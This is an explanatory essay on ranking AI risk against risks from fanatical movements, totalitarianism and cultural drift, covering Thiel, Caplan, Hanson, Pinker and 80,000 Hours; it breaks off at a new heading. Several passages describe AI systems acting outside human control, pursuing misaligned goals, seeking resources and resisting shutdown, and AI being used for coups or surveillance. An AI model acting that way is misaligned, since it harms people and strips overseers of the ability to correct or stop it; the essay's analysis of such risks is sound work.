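# Comparing the risks of AI with the risks of social and political movements: how to rank dangers that differ in kind

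## What is being compared, and how do the two dangers differ?

Some people think AI is the greatest danger of this century. Others give that place to a political or cultural force, such as totalitarian government, fanatical ideology or the decay of values that a society once shared. The disagreement matters to, for example, a donor deciding whether to spend ten million dollars on research into keeping AI systems under human control or on programmes that draw recruits away from violent extremist groups. Either choice implies a ranking of two dangers that have little in common, since one comes from a technology and the other from beliefs and the people and governments that act on them.

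### Hazards, risks and risk factors

A hazard is the source of a possible harm. A risk is the possible harm together with how likely it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, defines the two terms in nearly the same way. Disaster planners also consider exposure (who and what the hazard could reach) and vulnerability (how badly it would hurt them), as PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* explains. For example, a volcano on an empty island is a hazard, but it threatens nobody because nobody is exposed to it.

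An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. The part about potential comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* Without it, a political danger would have to kill everybody to qualify. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives permanent worldwide totalitarian rule as one of the cases that a definition based on extinction alone would miss. Some people doubt that early extinction would be very bad, for instance because they care much more about preventing suffering than about adding happiness. Greaves thinks even they would probably count permanent totalitarian rule as a catastrophe.

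A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely without being the catastrophe itself. The reference entry *Existential risk factor* contrasts it with a security factor, which makes the catastrophe less likely. Toby Ord gives war between great powers as an example of a risk factor. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he estimated that such wars add more than one percentage point of existential risk over the next century. Democratic decline is also mostly a risk factor, whereas extinction caused by AI is a catastrophe. A donor who asks which of those two is worse is comparing a cause with an outcome. Ord's estimate suggests asking instead how much the cause adds to the risk of catastrophe.

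Official lists of hazards give the donor little help. The *Definition* of a hazard used since 2017 by UNDRR, the UN's disaster-reduction office, covers any process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, damage or disruption, but it expressly excludes armed conflict and social instability. The UNDRR and International Science Council's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025), a preliminary list of 282 hazards, does include armed conflict, civil unrest and violence, as well as malware, but it has no entry for AI, an ideology or a regime. The criteria for the original list may explain these omissions. A hazard had to be measurable in space and time, and the compilers set aside complex human processes that they could not reduce to a few hazards. Fascism and AI would both have trouble meeting these criteria, which volcanic mudflows and stampedes met.

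### The kinds of AI risk and of movement risk

AI risk comes in four kinds. In an accident, a system fails at its job, for example by inventing a fact or writing faulty code. In misuse, a person deliberately uses a system to do harm, such as fraud or an attack on a computer network. In loss of control, AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. In a gradual loss of human influence, firms, governments and other institutions hand so much work and judgement to AI that they no longer need people, and so stop serving them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes this last kind at length and stresses that it can happen without any human or AI planning it.

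Most accounts of loss of control assume a misaligned AI, which pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend. An intent-aligned AI tries to do what the person or group in charge of it wants, whether good or bad. An AI that obeys well is easier to misuse, which is one reason a dangerous movement can also use AI as a tool.

Movement risk is the risk of great harm from an organised ideology, a regime it creates, or a broad change in a society's values. The Taiping rebels in nineteenth-century China were a fanatical movement that followed a self-proclaimed messiah in a war to cleanse the world of demons. The lasting regime has no historical example. Its extreme form is stable totalitarianism, which is total state control over a population for many centuries or for ever. A society's values can also change slowly without anyone choosing the change. The economist Robin Hanson uses the term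 "cultural drift" for harmful change in shared norms once selection between cultures has weakened, so that a society can keep a damaging norm for a long time without losing out to a neighbour that lacks it.

Of these, the fanatical movement has the most detailed definition. Althaus and co-authors, in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, give it three marks:

- absolute certainty about both facts and morals
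- a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them"
- readiness to use any means, including brutal violence

The marks recur in opposing ideologies. Rudolf Hess declared that Hitler was always right, the Khmer Rouge taught that their organisation could not make mistakes, and religious fundamentalists usually consider a holy book infallible. The danger is greatest when all three marks are present. A Nazi who thought the racial theory was only probably true could still change his mind, and hatred without a willingness to use violence does much less damage.

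Strong conviction is different from fanaticism. Martin Luther King held views that were radical for the time, but he stayed open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and rejected violence. Totalitarianism is a political system in which the state controls nearly all of life, while fanaticism is a state of mind. Althaus and co-authors argue that the state of mind usually comes first, since Hitler, Lenin and Mao all held fanatical views years before they took power. These cases are good evidence that fanatics can build totalitarian states, but poor evidence of how often they do, because they were chosen from the few who succeeded. Some scholars also read the contrast between North and South Korea as proof that institutions matter most. Althaus and co-authors reply that Kim Il Sung's ideology helped to create the North's institutions, which is plausible but makes the two causes hard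 to separate.

### Six differences

Intention is the most obvious difference. The Nazi state built camps in order to kill people. Most fears about losing control of AI involve harm that no human wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a harmless, small-scale example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

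Althaus and co-authors give intention great weight because people who kill on purpose are likely to do so again, and because better technology will make the future depend more on what powerful agents want. Their tally of atrocities therefore leaves out the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, which they blame on delusional theories of farming. This rule is reasonable for judging which people are dangerous, but it is odd for a comparison with AI, because the political harm most like an AI accident occurs when people apply a bad theory to a whole country without meaning to starve it.

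The historical evidence is also stronger for political dangers than for AI. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and murdered about a quarter of its population, according to an 80,000 Hours article on stable totalitarianism. No AI system has done anything comparable. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on incident records up to August 2026, finds clear real-world evidence of misuse and crime, while the case for loss of control still relies largely on laboratory studies and theory. But the worst political outcome, a regime that never ends, is as unprecedented as an AI takeover. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years, and the Kim dynasty has ruled North Korea for more than 75.

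Speed does little to distinguish the two dangers, because each can unfold quickly or slowly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, contrasts slow institutional drift with the older picture in which AI systems seize control abruptly. Among movements, Cambodia's catastrophe took a few years, whereas the scores that researchers use to track democracy have slipped since about 2004, with no single day on which a minister had to act. Slowness gives people time to respond, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would use it, because firms that profit from replacing workers with AI could use their growing wealth to shape the laws and opinions that might otherwise restrain them.

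The dangers differ in how reversible they are. Totalitarian regimes have fallen to foreign armies, resistance at home and trouble over the succession. They were vulnerable in all these ways because they depended on people. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, even the most murderous systems needed people to run them, and collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Extinction allows no recovery. Cases between these two are less clear. Nobody living after a seemingly permanent takeover could be certain that it was permanent, as Greaves observes, so calling a regime irreversible is always a forecast. A change of values raises another difficulty, because the people who would have to undo it now hold the new values.

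The two dangers also differ in whom they harm. A fanatical movement picks its victims by race, class or creed, so members of the favoured group may feel safe. Its victims can also include people with similar beliefs. Stalin executed Trotskyists, and the Islamic State murdered Muslims whom it judged insufficiently pious. An AI that escaped control could harm everyone, including its makers. Misuse of AI is more selective, as when people fake sexual images of someone without consent. Both dangers can also harm people not yet born, who have no say in a donor's decision or a minister's budget.

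The sixth difference, whether people agree that the thing is a harm at all, causes the most trouble. A movement's supporters see it as a remedy. Althaus and co-authors write that fanatics expect victory to redeem a vile world and bring in a perfect communist society, a Thousand-Year Reich or a religious paradise. Fanatics see whoever tries to stop them as the hazard. The dispute continues even after the results are known. In Russian polls, approval of Stalin's historical legacy rose from 28 per cent in 2012 to 63 per cent in 2023, long after historians had documented the purges.

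A minister can avoid part of this quarrel by ranking acts instead of movements. Nationalists, revolutionaries and believers may all accept that massacre is a harm while denying that their own side would commit one, and that denial is at least partly a question of fact. Ranking acts works less well when people disagree about which acts are harms. Althaus and co-authors surveyed 1,084 people and counted those who would create hell if it did not exist, wanted evil people to suffer unbearable pain for ever, and thought that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it. Between 11 and 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The questions were hypothetical and the sample for each country was small, so the exact figures deserve little trust. Still, some people apparently regard endless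 torture as justice and would not count it as a harm.

Even counting fanatics involves taking sides. Althaus and co-authors estimate that 500 million to 1 billion people might qualify, across Christian and Islamic fundamentalism, extreme ethno-nationalism and radical communism, but they admit that the number depends heavily on where one draws the line. Part of their evidence on American Christians is a survey in which about 20 per cent of adults agreed that God has called Christians to exercise dominion over American society. That statement mentions neither hatred nor violence, and many who agreed with it would reject being called fanatics. Cultural drift is even harder to assess neutrally, because two observers may agree on every statistic about the decline of churchgoing while one sees it as decay and the other as liberation.

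People also disagree about whether some outcomes of AI would be bad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some people may want less human control over AI, or may wish to free systems to which they have grown attached. Greaves allows that a takeover by a successor to humanity, even an artificial one, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the successor had the intelligence and sentience that make humans matter. In one version of gradual disempowerment, people stay rich but lose their say over the economy, and some would be content with that. Still, most disputes about an AI disaster are about whether it will happen, while disputes about movements are also about whether the result would be a disaster, which better forecasts cannot settle.

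### Four questions inside "which is worse?"

Someone who asks which danger is worse may be asking which is likelier, which would do more harm if it came, which has the greater expected loss, or which deserves the next hour or dollar. Expected loss is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, then added up:

expected loss = (probability₁ × harm₁) + (probability₂ × harm₂) + …

The answers can conflict. Suppose hazards A and B each have only one possible outcome, and a million dollars of prevention would cut the chance of A from 10 to 9 per cent and the chance of B from 0.5 to 0.499 per cent.

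| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance this century | 10% | 0.5% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1 million | 100 million |
| Expected loss | 100,000 deaths | 500,000 deaths |
| Expected deaths averted by the next $1 million | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Hazard A is more likely, but hazard B would do more harm and has five times the expected loss. The next million dollars still does ten times as much good against A, because A is easier to prevent. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which hazard is worse. The calculations also assume that one unit, here deaths, captures what matters about both hazards, and some philosophers deny that dangers as different as AI and tyranny share such a unit.

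80,000 Hours' assessment of stable totalitarianism is a real example of the same split. The organisation calls it a fate as bad as extinction or worse, but its chance is below 1 per cent on a highly simplified calculation. 80,000 Hours knows of nobody who works on the problem full time, and guesses that the world spends between $10 million and $100 million a year on somewhat related work. Such neglect normally makes extra effort more valuable, but wars, uprisings and failed successions are hard for any individual to influence. The organisation ranks the problem somewhat below its highest priorities, but still recommends it to people who think such a regime is more likely than 80,000 Hours does, or who are unusually well placed to work on it.

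## Who ranks political or cultural dangers against AI, and on what arguments?

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, is unusually open about ranking a political danger above AI. In an October 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, he said people should worry about both technological catastrophe and a one-world totalitarian state, but should be "way more worried" about the totalitarian state "because no one's worried about it". He had made a weaker claim that February, when he told the economist Tyler Cowen on the podcast Conversations with Tyler that such a state was "at least as scary" as the other existential risks.

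### Thiel on the one-world state

Thiel takes his names for the two dangers from the Bible. Armageddon is the destruction of the world, which he thinks nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI could now bring about. The Antichrist, in Christian tradition a deceiver who rules before the end, is his name for a totalitarian world state or for whoever leads it. A reader can drop the theology and keep most of the argument, which runs as follows:

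1. Modern technology could destroy the world, and fears that AI will do so deserve a serious hearing.
2. The usual proposal for preventing this is a global authority with strong powers. Thiel's example is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses global government and intensive policing as protection against technologies that a few people could use to wreck civilisation. For AI, Thiel says, this would mean monitoring every keystroke everywhere.
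3. A world state would become a tyranny, since no rival could check it and nobody could leave.
4. People who are frightened enough will accept such a state anyway.
5. Because the world state looks like the cure for other dangers, hardly anyone counts it as a danger.
6. People should therefore worry about it more than they worry about AI.

Thiel ranks the danger of a world state first because people neglect it. Someone could accept that reason and still think an AI catastrophe is both more likely and worse.

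Thiel's evidence of neglect is that educated people will happily discuss Armageddon but find talk of the Antichrist bizarre. This shows at most that a religious word is taboo, and even that is doubtful. In *Corrupting the Katechon*, the theologian Douglas Farrow (2026) says it is untrue that nobody talks about the Antichrist. People who study catastrophic risks have not ignored the secular version, totalitarianism, either. Bostrom helped to commission a book chapter on it in 2005. Thiel has a better case if he means that little effort goes into prevention, since 80,000 Hours found that almost nobody works full time on preventing a totalitarian regime that never ends.

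The fourth step, that fear brings the tyrant to power, began with a plot problem in two novels from the start of the twentieth century, one by Vladimir Solovyov and one by Robert Hugh Benson. In both, a charming dictator wins the whole world with hypnotic speeches, but neither author gives people a believable reason to submit. Thiel thinks the atomic bomb supplied that reason, and that a modern version of the dictator would talk constantly about Armageddon and then offer safety from it.

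*Voyages to the End of the World*, a 2025 essay in *First Things* by Thiel and Sam Wolfe, recounts earlier calls for world government. In 1943 the American politician Wendell Willkie published *One World*, a best-selling argument for it. A 1946 film, *One World or None*, called for worldwide control of atomic energy as a matter of life or death. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the bomb, agreed that lasting peace required a world government, and President Kennedy raised the idea of enforced global peace again in 1963.

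This history counts against Thiel. The fear of nuclear war was intense and well founded, and famous people proposed the world government he dreads, but none was formed. Instead, the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms-control treaties and remained separate, hostile states. Thiel and Wolfe can reply that people now also fear AI, climate change and engineered diseases. But it is hard to see why fear of AI should unite governments when fear of nuclear war did not.

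Thiel and Wolfe's second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist* (July 2026), has the same weakness. The extracts in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) discuss Pope Benedict XVI and the liberal theologian Hans Küng, and compare Küng's plan for an ethic shared by all religions to the Antichrist's promise of peace. The extracts describe an attractive tyrant but give little explanation of how such a person would get China, India and the United States to give up their armies.

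Cowen raised a similar doubt in the 2024 interview. He thought a collapse into disorder was much more likely than a world state, citing the Balkans, the Middle East and the difficulty of imagining China taking over India. Thiel replied that he too would have expected chaos after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but that they led instead to the Patriot Act, the American law that widened state surveillance, and to such close tracking of money that a secret Swiss bank account became hard to keep. This is good evidence that frightened people accept surveillance, but weak evidence for world government, because a single national legislature passed the Patriot Act and later let parts of it lapse.

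### Does regulation lead towards world government?

Thiel has also described a slower route, without a dictator or a crisis. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, he said the American drug regulator in effect regulates drugs worldwide, because other countries defer to it. He said the same of the American nuclear regulator, and claimed that nobody could design a small modular reactor and simply build it in Argentina.

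Countries do defer in this way, but they can stop when they want to. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine in December 2020, nine days before the United States did. Argentina started building a small reactor of its own design, called CAREM, in 2014 under its own regulator. Money troubles, rather than the obstacle Thiel described, have since delayed the project. A world state would need the power to punish a country that went its own way, and neither American regulator has that power.

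Thiel's remarks about China are hard to reconcile with this part of the argument. At the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2026, according to the National Catholic Reporter, he accused Pope Leo XIV of "working for the Chinese Communists". He reasoned that the pope's call to regulate AI might sway American politicians but not Chinese ones, and so would slow only one side of the race. If that is right, regulating AI weakens the United States relative to a rival rather than merging the two countries. Thiel could answer that advocates who see China ignoring the rules will demand a body strong enough to enforce them, but he would have to show that they could get it.

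Thiel has nonetheless hardened his position. In lectures in Nashville in September and October 2026, he cast efforts to rein in AI as a path to centralised control, according to *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026). He also said that effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and funds much work on AI risk, had "brainwashed" many people in the field. Also in September, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call. All three have a great deal to lose from heavy regulation, and the step they endorsed begins with companies rather than a global police force.

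Thiel also opposes limits on AI because he thinks stagnation breeds tyranny. If the economy stops growing, one person can gain only at another's expense, and he expects politics to become nastier and more autocratic. His interview with Douthat, excerpted in *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025), opened with his old thesis that technology outside computing has stalled. Hard times have helped dictators, as in Germany in the early 1930s, but Japan has grown very slowly since the early 1990s and is still a democracy. A century without growth anywhere might be worse, but few proposals to regulate AI would cause that unless AI were almost the only source of growth left.

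Thiel comes close to saying that it is. He told Douthat that without AI "there's just nothing going on". Yet in the same interview he guessed that AI was about as important as the internet of the late 1990s, more than a "nothing burger" but less than a total transformation of society, and perhaps not enough to end the stagnation. These views are hard to reconcile. Slowing a technology only as important as the early internet would do some harm, but it would hardly push the world into a century of poverty and dictatorship. If AI is important enough for a slowdown to have that effect, it is probably also powerful enough to be dangerous.

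### Could AI strengthen the tyranny that Thiel fears?

A powerful AI would also change the odds of tyranny. Past dictators needed people to run their regimes. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, clerks and police, a ruler would have fewer people to fear. These systems could also read and sort far more intercepted messages than the staff of any secret police could. Thiel describes AI regulation as requiring the monitoring of every keystroke, which would itself be a job for AI.

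Thiel told Cowen that he was uncomfortable with how strongly AI seems to reward size, and repeated an old line of his: if cryptocurrency is libertarian, "why can't we say that AI is communist?" In another interview he agreed that face recognition could help the Chinese state track people everywhere, though he thought such talk of AI was somewhat exaggerated. His low estimate of AI therefore leads him to give less weight to both AI catastrophe and AI-assisted tyranny, and anyone with a higher estimate has to rate both dangers higher.

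Thiel's own theology includes a warning on the same point. He says that the katechon, a biblical term for whatever holds the Antichrist back, always risks becoming what it restrains. In his example, anti-communism stopped one bid for world control and then, after 1989, became the "new world order" of American leaders. By the same logic, a government that builds the strongest possible AI to avoid domination by China or by global regulators could become the dominating power.

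Several critics look at Thiel's motives. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, observes that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate his businesses, including Palantir. Daniel Rober, a Catholic scholar who spoke to the National Catholic Reporter, thinks the ideas scapegoat the left and help right-wing authoritarians. Thiel's argument can serve his interests and still be sound, so Lichtenberg's observation is only a reason to check the premises. Lichtenberg's more serious complaint is that calling regulators servants of the Antichrist leaves no room to discuss whether a given rule is good. Thiel has used such language about named people. The Week's *Religion* quotes him describing the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and giving the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and the AI researcher Eliezer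 Yudkowsky as examples.

He sometimes takes a more moderate position. He told the Hoover Institution that "One world or none" sounds like a complete list of options, whereas "Antichrist or Armageddon" sounds like two bad ones and prompts people to look for a third. On trade, his third option was to keep signing treaties but have sceptics negotiate them. A similar approach to AI treaties, with people who fear world government among the negotiators, would be compatible with a good deal of regulation.

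### Caplan on world government as the cure

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, wrote the chapter that Bostrom helped to commission. He makes the case more tightly and without invoking the Antichrist. In a preview on the economics site Econlib (2005), he asked why the worst totalitarian regimes had either fallen quickly or, like the Soviet Union and China, become much less murderous once Stalin and Mao died. Totalitarianism may be inherently short-lived, but if its early failures were luck, a future regime could last indefinitely.

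Caplan focuses on succession, arguing that a regime survives its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it. If a totalitarian state has freer neighbours, its rising officials must learn from them or the state will fall dangerously far behind, but what the officials learn tends to demoralise them. A world government would avoid this problem because it would have no neighbours to keep up with or to weaken its officials' faith. Caplan concluded that the great political danger was movement towards world government, and the great technological danger was "anything that helps solve the problem of succession".

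Caplan linked totalitarianism to other catastrophes in the finished chapter, which he quoted on Econlib when the book appeared in 2008. He wrote that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government, and that those who want countries to unite against threats to humanity should consider that "unification itself is the greater threat". He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand years, and added that he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

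Caplan shows that a safeguard against one catastrophe can raise the chance of another, so a plan for global control of AI should account for that risk. He also gives a reason, beyond general dislike of big government, why a world tyranny might outlast a national one.

Caplan's argument does not establish that world government is worse than the dangers it might prevent. That conclusion also requires the other dangers to be small, as Caplan assumed in 2008. Of the dangers covered in the book, from asteroids to AI, only nuclear war made him hesitate, and he was not sure that any of the others threatened his life more than air travel. A reader replied that death from AI seemed many times more likely than death in a plane crash, and that the end of civilisation would also destroy a very long future. Caplan's conclusion depends heavily on which of them was right about how serious these dangers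 are, and his theory of succession does not help settle that.

He also assumes that large dangers call for large governments. Another reader noted that the people watching for asteroids wanted a few tens of millions of dollars for telescopes, not a world government. It is also not obvious that every world government would turn totalitarian. In the comments on the 2005 preview, one reader argued that a planned federation with divided powers would be safer than an empire formed by conquest, and that a would-be despot would lack the foreign enemy despots usually rely on. A second reader answered that governments routinely ignore constitutions and would do so more freely if nobody could leave. Neither side had much evidence, because no federation has ever governed the whole world.

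Caplan's general advice is that "moderation and inaction are underrated". He wrote that countries that did nothing about poverty often grew rich, while some that waged total war on it starved. This is sensible advice for problems that don't grow while people wait, but poor advice for a spreading epidemic or a misaligned AI that is about to gain control of its own computers. Failing to prevent a catastrophe may also lead to tyranny, because chaos can produce dictators, as one reader said of Germany in the 1920s and 1930s.

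Since 2005, Caplan's remark about technology has become more relevant to AI than his remark about world government. Because AI systems do not age, a ruler who could hand policing and censorship to AI systems that still served the founder's aims would have solved much of the succession problem, perhaps without conquering other countries.

### Hanson on cultural drift

Robin Hanson, a colleague of Caplan's at George Mason, worries about cultural drift, a danger that does not require a tyrant. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) he treats cultures somewhat as a biologist treats species. People copy norms about marriage, work, war and worship from those around them, usually without knowing what they are good for. Bad norms arise all the time, but in his account they stayed rare because groups that held them shrank, lost wars or copied more successful neighbours.

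If fifty villages out of a thousand adopted a norm that left them with too few children, those fifty would be small or empty in a few generations, and the other 950 would carry on. If the thousand villages had instead merged into one culture with the same schools, films and ideals, and that culture adopted the norm, everyone would have it and there would be no successful neighbour to copy.

Hanson thinks the modern world has moved towards the second case in several ways. Trade, empire and mass media have merged many thousands of local cultures into a few large ones, whose elites increasingly resemble one another. Wealth and peace now keep societies with damaging norms from starving or being conquered. Norms also change faster, partly because reformers now change them on purpose, so more harmful norms arise while fewer are eliminated.

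Hanson's main evidence is falling fertility. A population needs roughly 2.1 children per woman to stay steady. At 1.4, each generation is about two-thirds the size of the one before, and the fourth is about 30 per cent of the first. He expects a shrinking population to produce fewer new ideas and a stalling economy. Small, insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, could eventually replace the present culture, much as Christians gradually took over the Roman Empire.

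The arithmetic is sound, and the fall in births is real and very widespread. It is less clear that cultural drift explains it. Cheap contraception, long schooling and costly housing are a more direct explanation, and a culture under strong competitive pressure might have adopted all three. Hanson could reply that a healthier process would have produced a norm to counter the fall by now, but that is difficult to test with one world and a few decades of data.

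The word "harmful" is also a problem, because selection favours norms that help a group survive and spread, and these can include slavery, the subjection of women and a taste for conquest. Many people regard the decline of these norms as the best change of the last three centuries, and it happened while selection, on Hanson's own account, was getting weaker. His argument is strongest for outcomes that nearly everyone would dislike, such as a civilisation losing the ability to maintain its hospitals.

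In this theory, Hanson treats human-level AI mostly as a possible remedy, because machines that could do people's work would keep the economy and research going as the population fell. If many competing groups built many kinds of these machines, they could also restore the diversity and selection that human cultures have lost. But human-level AI would have to arrive in time, and Hanson has long expected it later than most people in the field do.

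He has not directly ranked drift against AI the way Thiel ranks his two dangers, so readers have to infer a ranking from arguments he mostly makes separately. He calls drift a fundamental problem for civilisation. On AI, he has argued for years against the idea that one system will suddenly outgrow all others and seize control, and he thinks much fear of AI is really fear of a future whose inhabitants will have different values from ours. Together, these views suggest that he worries more about drift. But that ranking depends partly on his willingness to regard AI systems as humanity's descendants, even if they are very unlike us. Someone who thinks that replacement by such systems would be a catastrophe would see his remedy for drift as that same catastrophe.

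### The case for putting AI first

80,000 Hours ranks the problems that it thinks most need more people, judging each by its scale, how neglected it is and how easily extra work could solve it. It puts power-seeking AI first and extreme power concentration second.

80,000 Hours ranks AI first because it thinks companies will probably build very capable AI systems that plan towards long-term goals, and developers cannot yet reliably control what those goals are. A system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it reach the goal. Such systems could become able to overpower humanity, and competition could lead companies to deploy them despite the warning signs. 80,000 Hours also thinks that few people work on the problem compared with its size, and that more people could make a difference.

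A sceptic can attack any link in the argument. If, for illustration, each of the four links before the point about neglect had a 50 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of disaster would be about 6 per cent. A 6 per cent chance of losing everyone's future is still an enormous expected loss, so the ranking does not require anyone to think disaster likely. But the ranking depends heavily on the size of the stakes, so anyone who finds a political outcome with equally large stakes could challenge it.

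Extreme power concentration, which is close to such an outcome, ranks second on the list. It means that a very small group gains lasting control over everyone else, and 80,000 Hours thinks it could happen mainly because of AI. The group might stage a coup with AI systems in place of loyal troops, or it might own the machines that do most of the world's work. This is partly a movement risk, since the group could be a fanatical party, but it could also be a company or an elected government. The top two entries both concern who ends up in charge of very capable AI, with nobody in charge in the first and a very small group in the second, so the list does not really rank a technology above politics.

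### Pinker on authoritarian populism

Thiel, a conservative, and Caplan and Hanson, economists with libertarian leanings, fear political dangers such as world government, communism and a complacent global elite. The psychologist Steven Pinker, by contrast, is clearly more worried about authoritarian populism than about an AI takeover, though he assigns no numbers. *Enlightenment Now* (2018) dismisses the idea of a takeover and treats authoritarian populism, with Donald Trump as the leading example, as a serious threat to human progress.

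Pinker objects to populism because it attacks the institutions that let a society notice and correct its mistakes, such as courts, a free press, scientific agencies and international agreements. Leaders who claim to speak for the true people have little patience with these institutions. He argues against fear of AI on the grounds that intelligence is the ability to reach goals and does not include a wish to dominate. In his view, humans have that wish because they evolved in competition with one another, and engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. He also finds it absurd to suppose that a system clever enough to take over the world would be too stupid to understand what its makers meant.

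Most populist governments leave office without ending democracy, so the danger Pinker fears from populism is lasting damage, not extinction. He thought populism might fade as its older supporters died. His argument about AI has held up less well. An AI system can seek power because power is useful for some other goal, even if it has no wish to dominate. It can also understand perfectly what its makers meant and still pursue a different goal because training rewarded that goal. Pinker wrote before the present kind of AI existed, when it was easier to picture an AI as a tool whose goals an engineer types in.

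### Which premises decide the ranking?

These people disagree about how powerful AI will become, and much else in their arguments follows from that. Thiel guessed in 2025 that AI would be about as big as the early internet. Caplan saw no clear threat from AI in 2008. 80,000 Hours plans for AI systems that could outmatch humanity.

By late 2026 the low estimates look wrong about what AI can do, which is far more than the internet could do in the late 1990s. In February 2024 Thiel told Cowen that some people expected AI to solve all the problems in the US Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school pupils, within three to five years. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard in the harder international contest in July 2025. AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and AI agents often finish programming jobs that would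 take a skilled person a day or more.

Thiel's fallback argument is that progress stalled because institutions and conformist habits got in the way, not because the world lacked clever people. This could still hold for much of the economy, since a hospital or a ministry can take years to change how it works, but it is less convincing for the dangers of AI. A misaligned system could do harm without institutions changing first, and a dictator who wants automated surveillance can order it.

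More powerful AI strengthens 80,000 Hours' case for ranking AI first, but it does not necessarily settle the ranking, because it also makes the political dangers worse. It could keep Caplan's totalitarian regime in power permanently, and it makes Pinker's populist harder to remove. It most weakens the ranking of someone who fears tyranny but expects AI to matter little, because a permanent tyranny would now most likely arise with the help of AI.

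Thiel's and Caplan's remaining worry is that the measures taken against AI could themselves be politically dangerous, and that depends on how many people could build a dangerous system. While building one takes a vast data centre, a few governments could agree to inspect one another's largest sites, as nuclear powers have inspected missile bases, without monitoring everyone else's computers. If the cost falls until a small company could build one in a rented building, inspectors would have to look in many more places, and the choice between the two dangers would be much closer to the one Thiel describes.

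## Can dangers without a common measure be ranked at all?

People who call AI and a political movement "apples and oranges" usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. No single unit measures both dangers.
2. Nobody can rank two things unless a single unit measures both.
3. So nobody can rank the two dangers.

The first premise may well be true. Deaths measure part of the harm an AI disaster or a tyranny would do, but a tyranny also takes away people's freedom, and there is no agreed rate for converting lost freedom into an equivalent number of deaths. The second premise is false, because a ranking needs only an order. Geologists can rank the hardness of minerals by seeing which scratches which, without measuring how much harder one is than another. Diamond scratches quartz and quartz scratches talc, so diamond is the hardest of the three.

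Two things can be ranked even if they have no common measure. In the oldest known example of incommensurability, the Pythagoreans, a Greek school of philosophers and mathematicians, discovered that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal. Andersson and Herlitz point out in *Value Incommensurability*, a 2022 collection of philosophical papers, that the diagonal is still clearly longer.

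In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Ruth Chang therefore separates two ideas. Two things are incommensurable if no common unit measures the value of both. They are incomparable if neither is better, they are not equal, and no other positive comparison holds between them. Incomparable things are always incommensurable, but the reverse does not follow. No unit measures the value of both a new car and a donation to Oxfam, yet the donation may be morally better. Many philosophers use "incommensurable" for both ideas, which may be why the second premise sounds more plausible than it is.

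Anyone who argues that AI and political dangers cannot be ranked would have to show that they are incomparable, and the lack of a common unit does not show that.

### More dangerous in what respect?

Chang argues that every comparison is made in some respect. We can't say whether a stick is greater than a billiard ball without specifying a respect, such as length or mass. Apples and oranges can be compared by weight, and Chang adds that apples are worse than oranges at preventing scurvy.

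"More dangerous" is incomplete in the same way. It could mean likely to kill more people this century, more likely to permanently ruin humanity's future, or likely to take away more freedom. Suppose an AI accident kills a million people in a week but leaves every government as it was, while a new regime kills 50,000 people and rules 30 million by terror for forty years. The accident is worse in deaths and the regime is worse in lost freedom. Deciding which is worse overall is harder, because the answer depends on how much deaths and freedom each matter.

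Two things cannot be compared in a respect that does not apply to both. The number four is neither more nor less tasty than beauty, since neither could have a taste, and Chang calls such pairs noncomparable. AI accidents and massacres may be noncomparable in cruelty, because a massacre is cruel but a fault in a computer program is arguably neither cruel nor kind. Someone who says that Nazism cannot be compared with a software failure may mean that only Nazism was evil. Even if that is true, people can still compare how much harm each did.

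Some people who refuse to compare two things have in effect already ranked them. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of someone who is indignant at being offered a large sum to leave a spouse for a month. He thought that refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of what it takes to have such a relationship. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, describes the reply that people who won't sell a friendship seem to put it well above the money, whereas if two things are incomparable, neither ranks above the other. A survivor of a massacre who is appalled to hear it compared with a chatbot's mistake is probably also ranking the massacre as far worse.

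### Extreme harms against trivial ones

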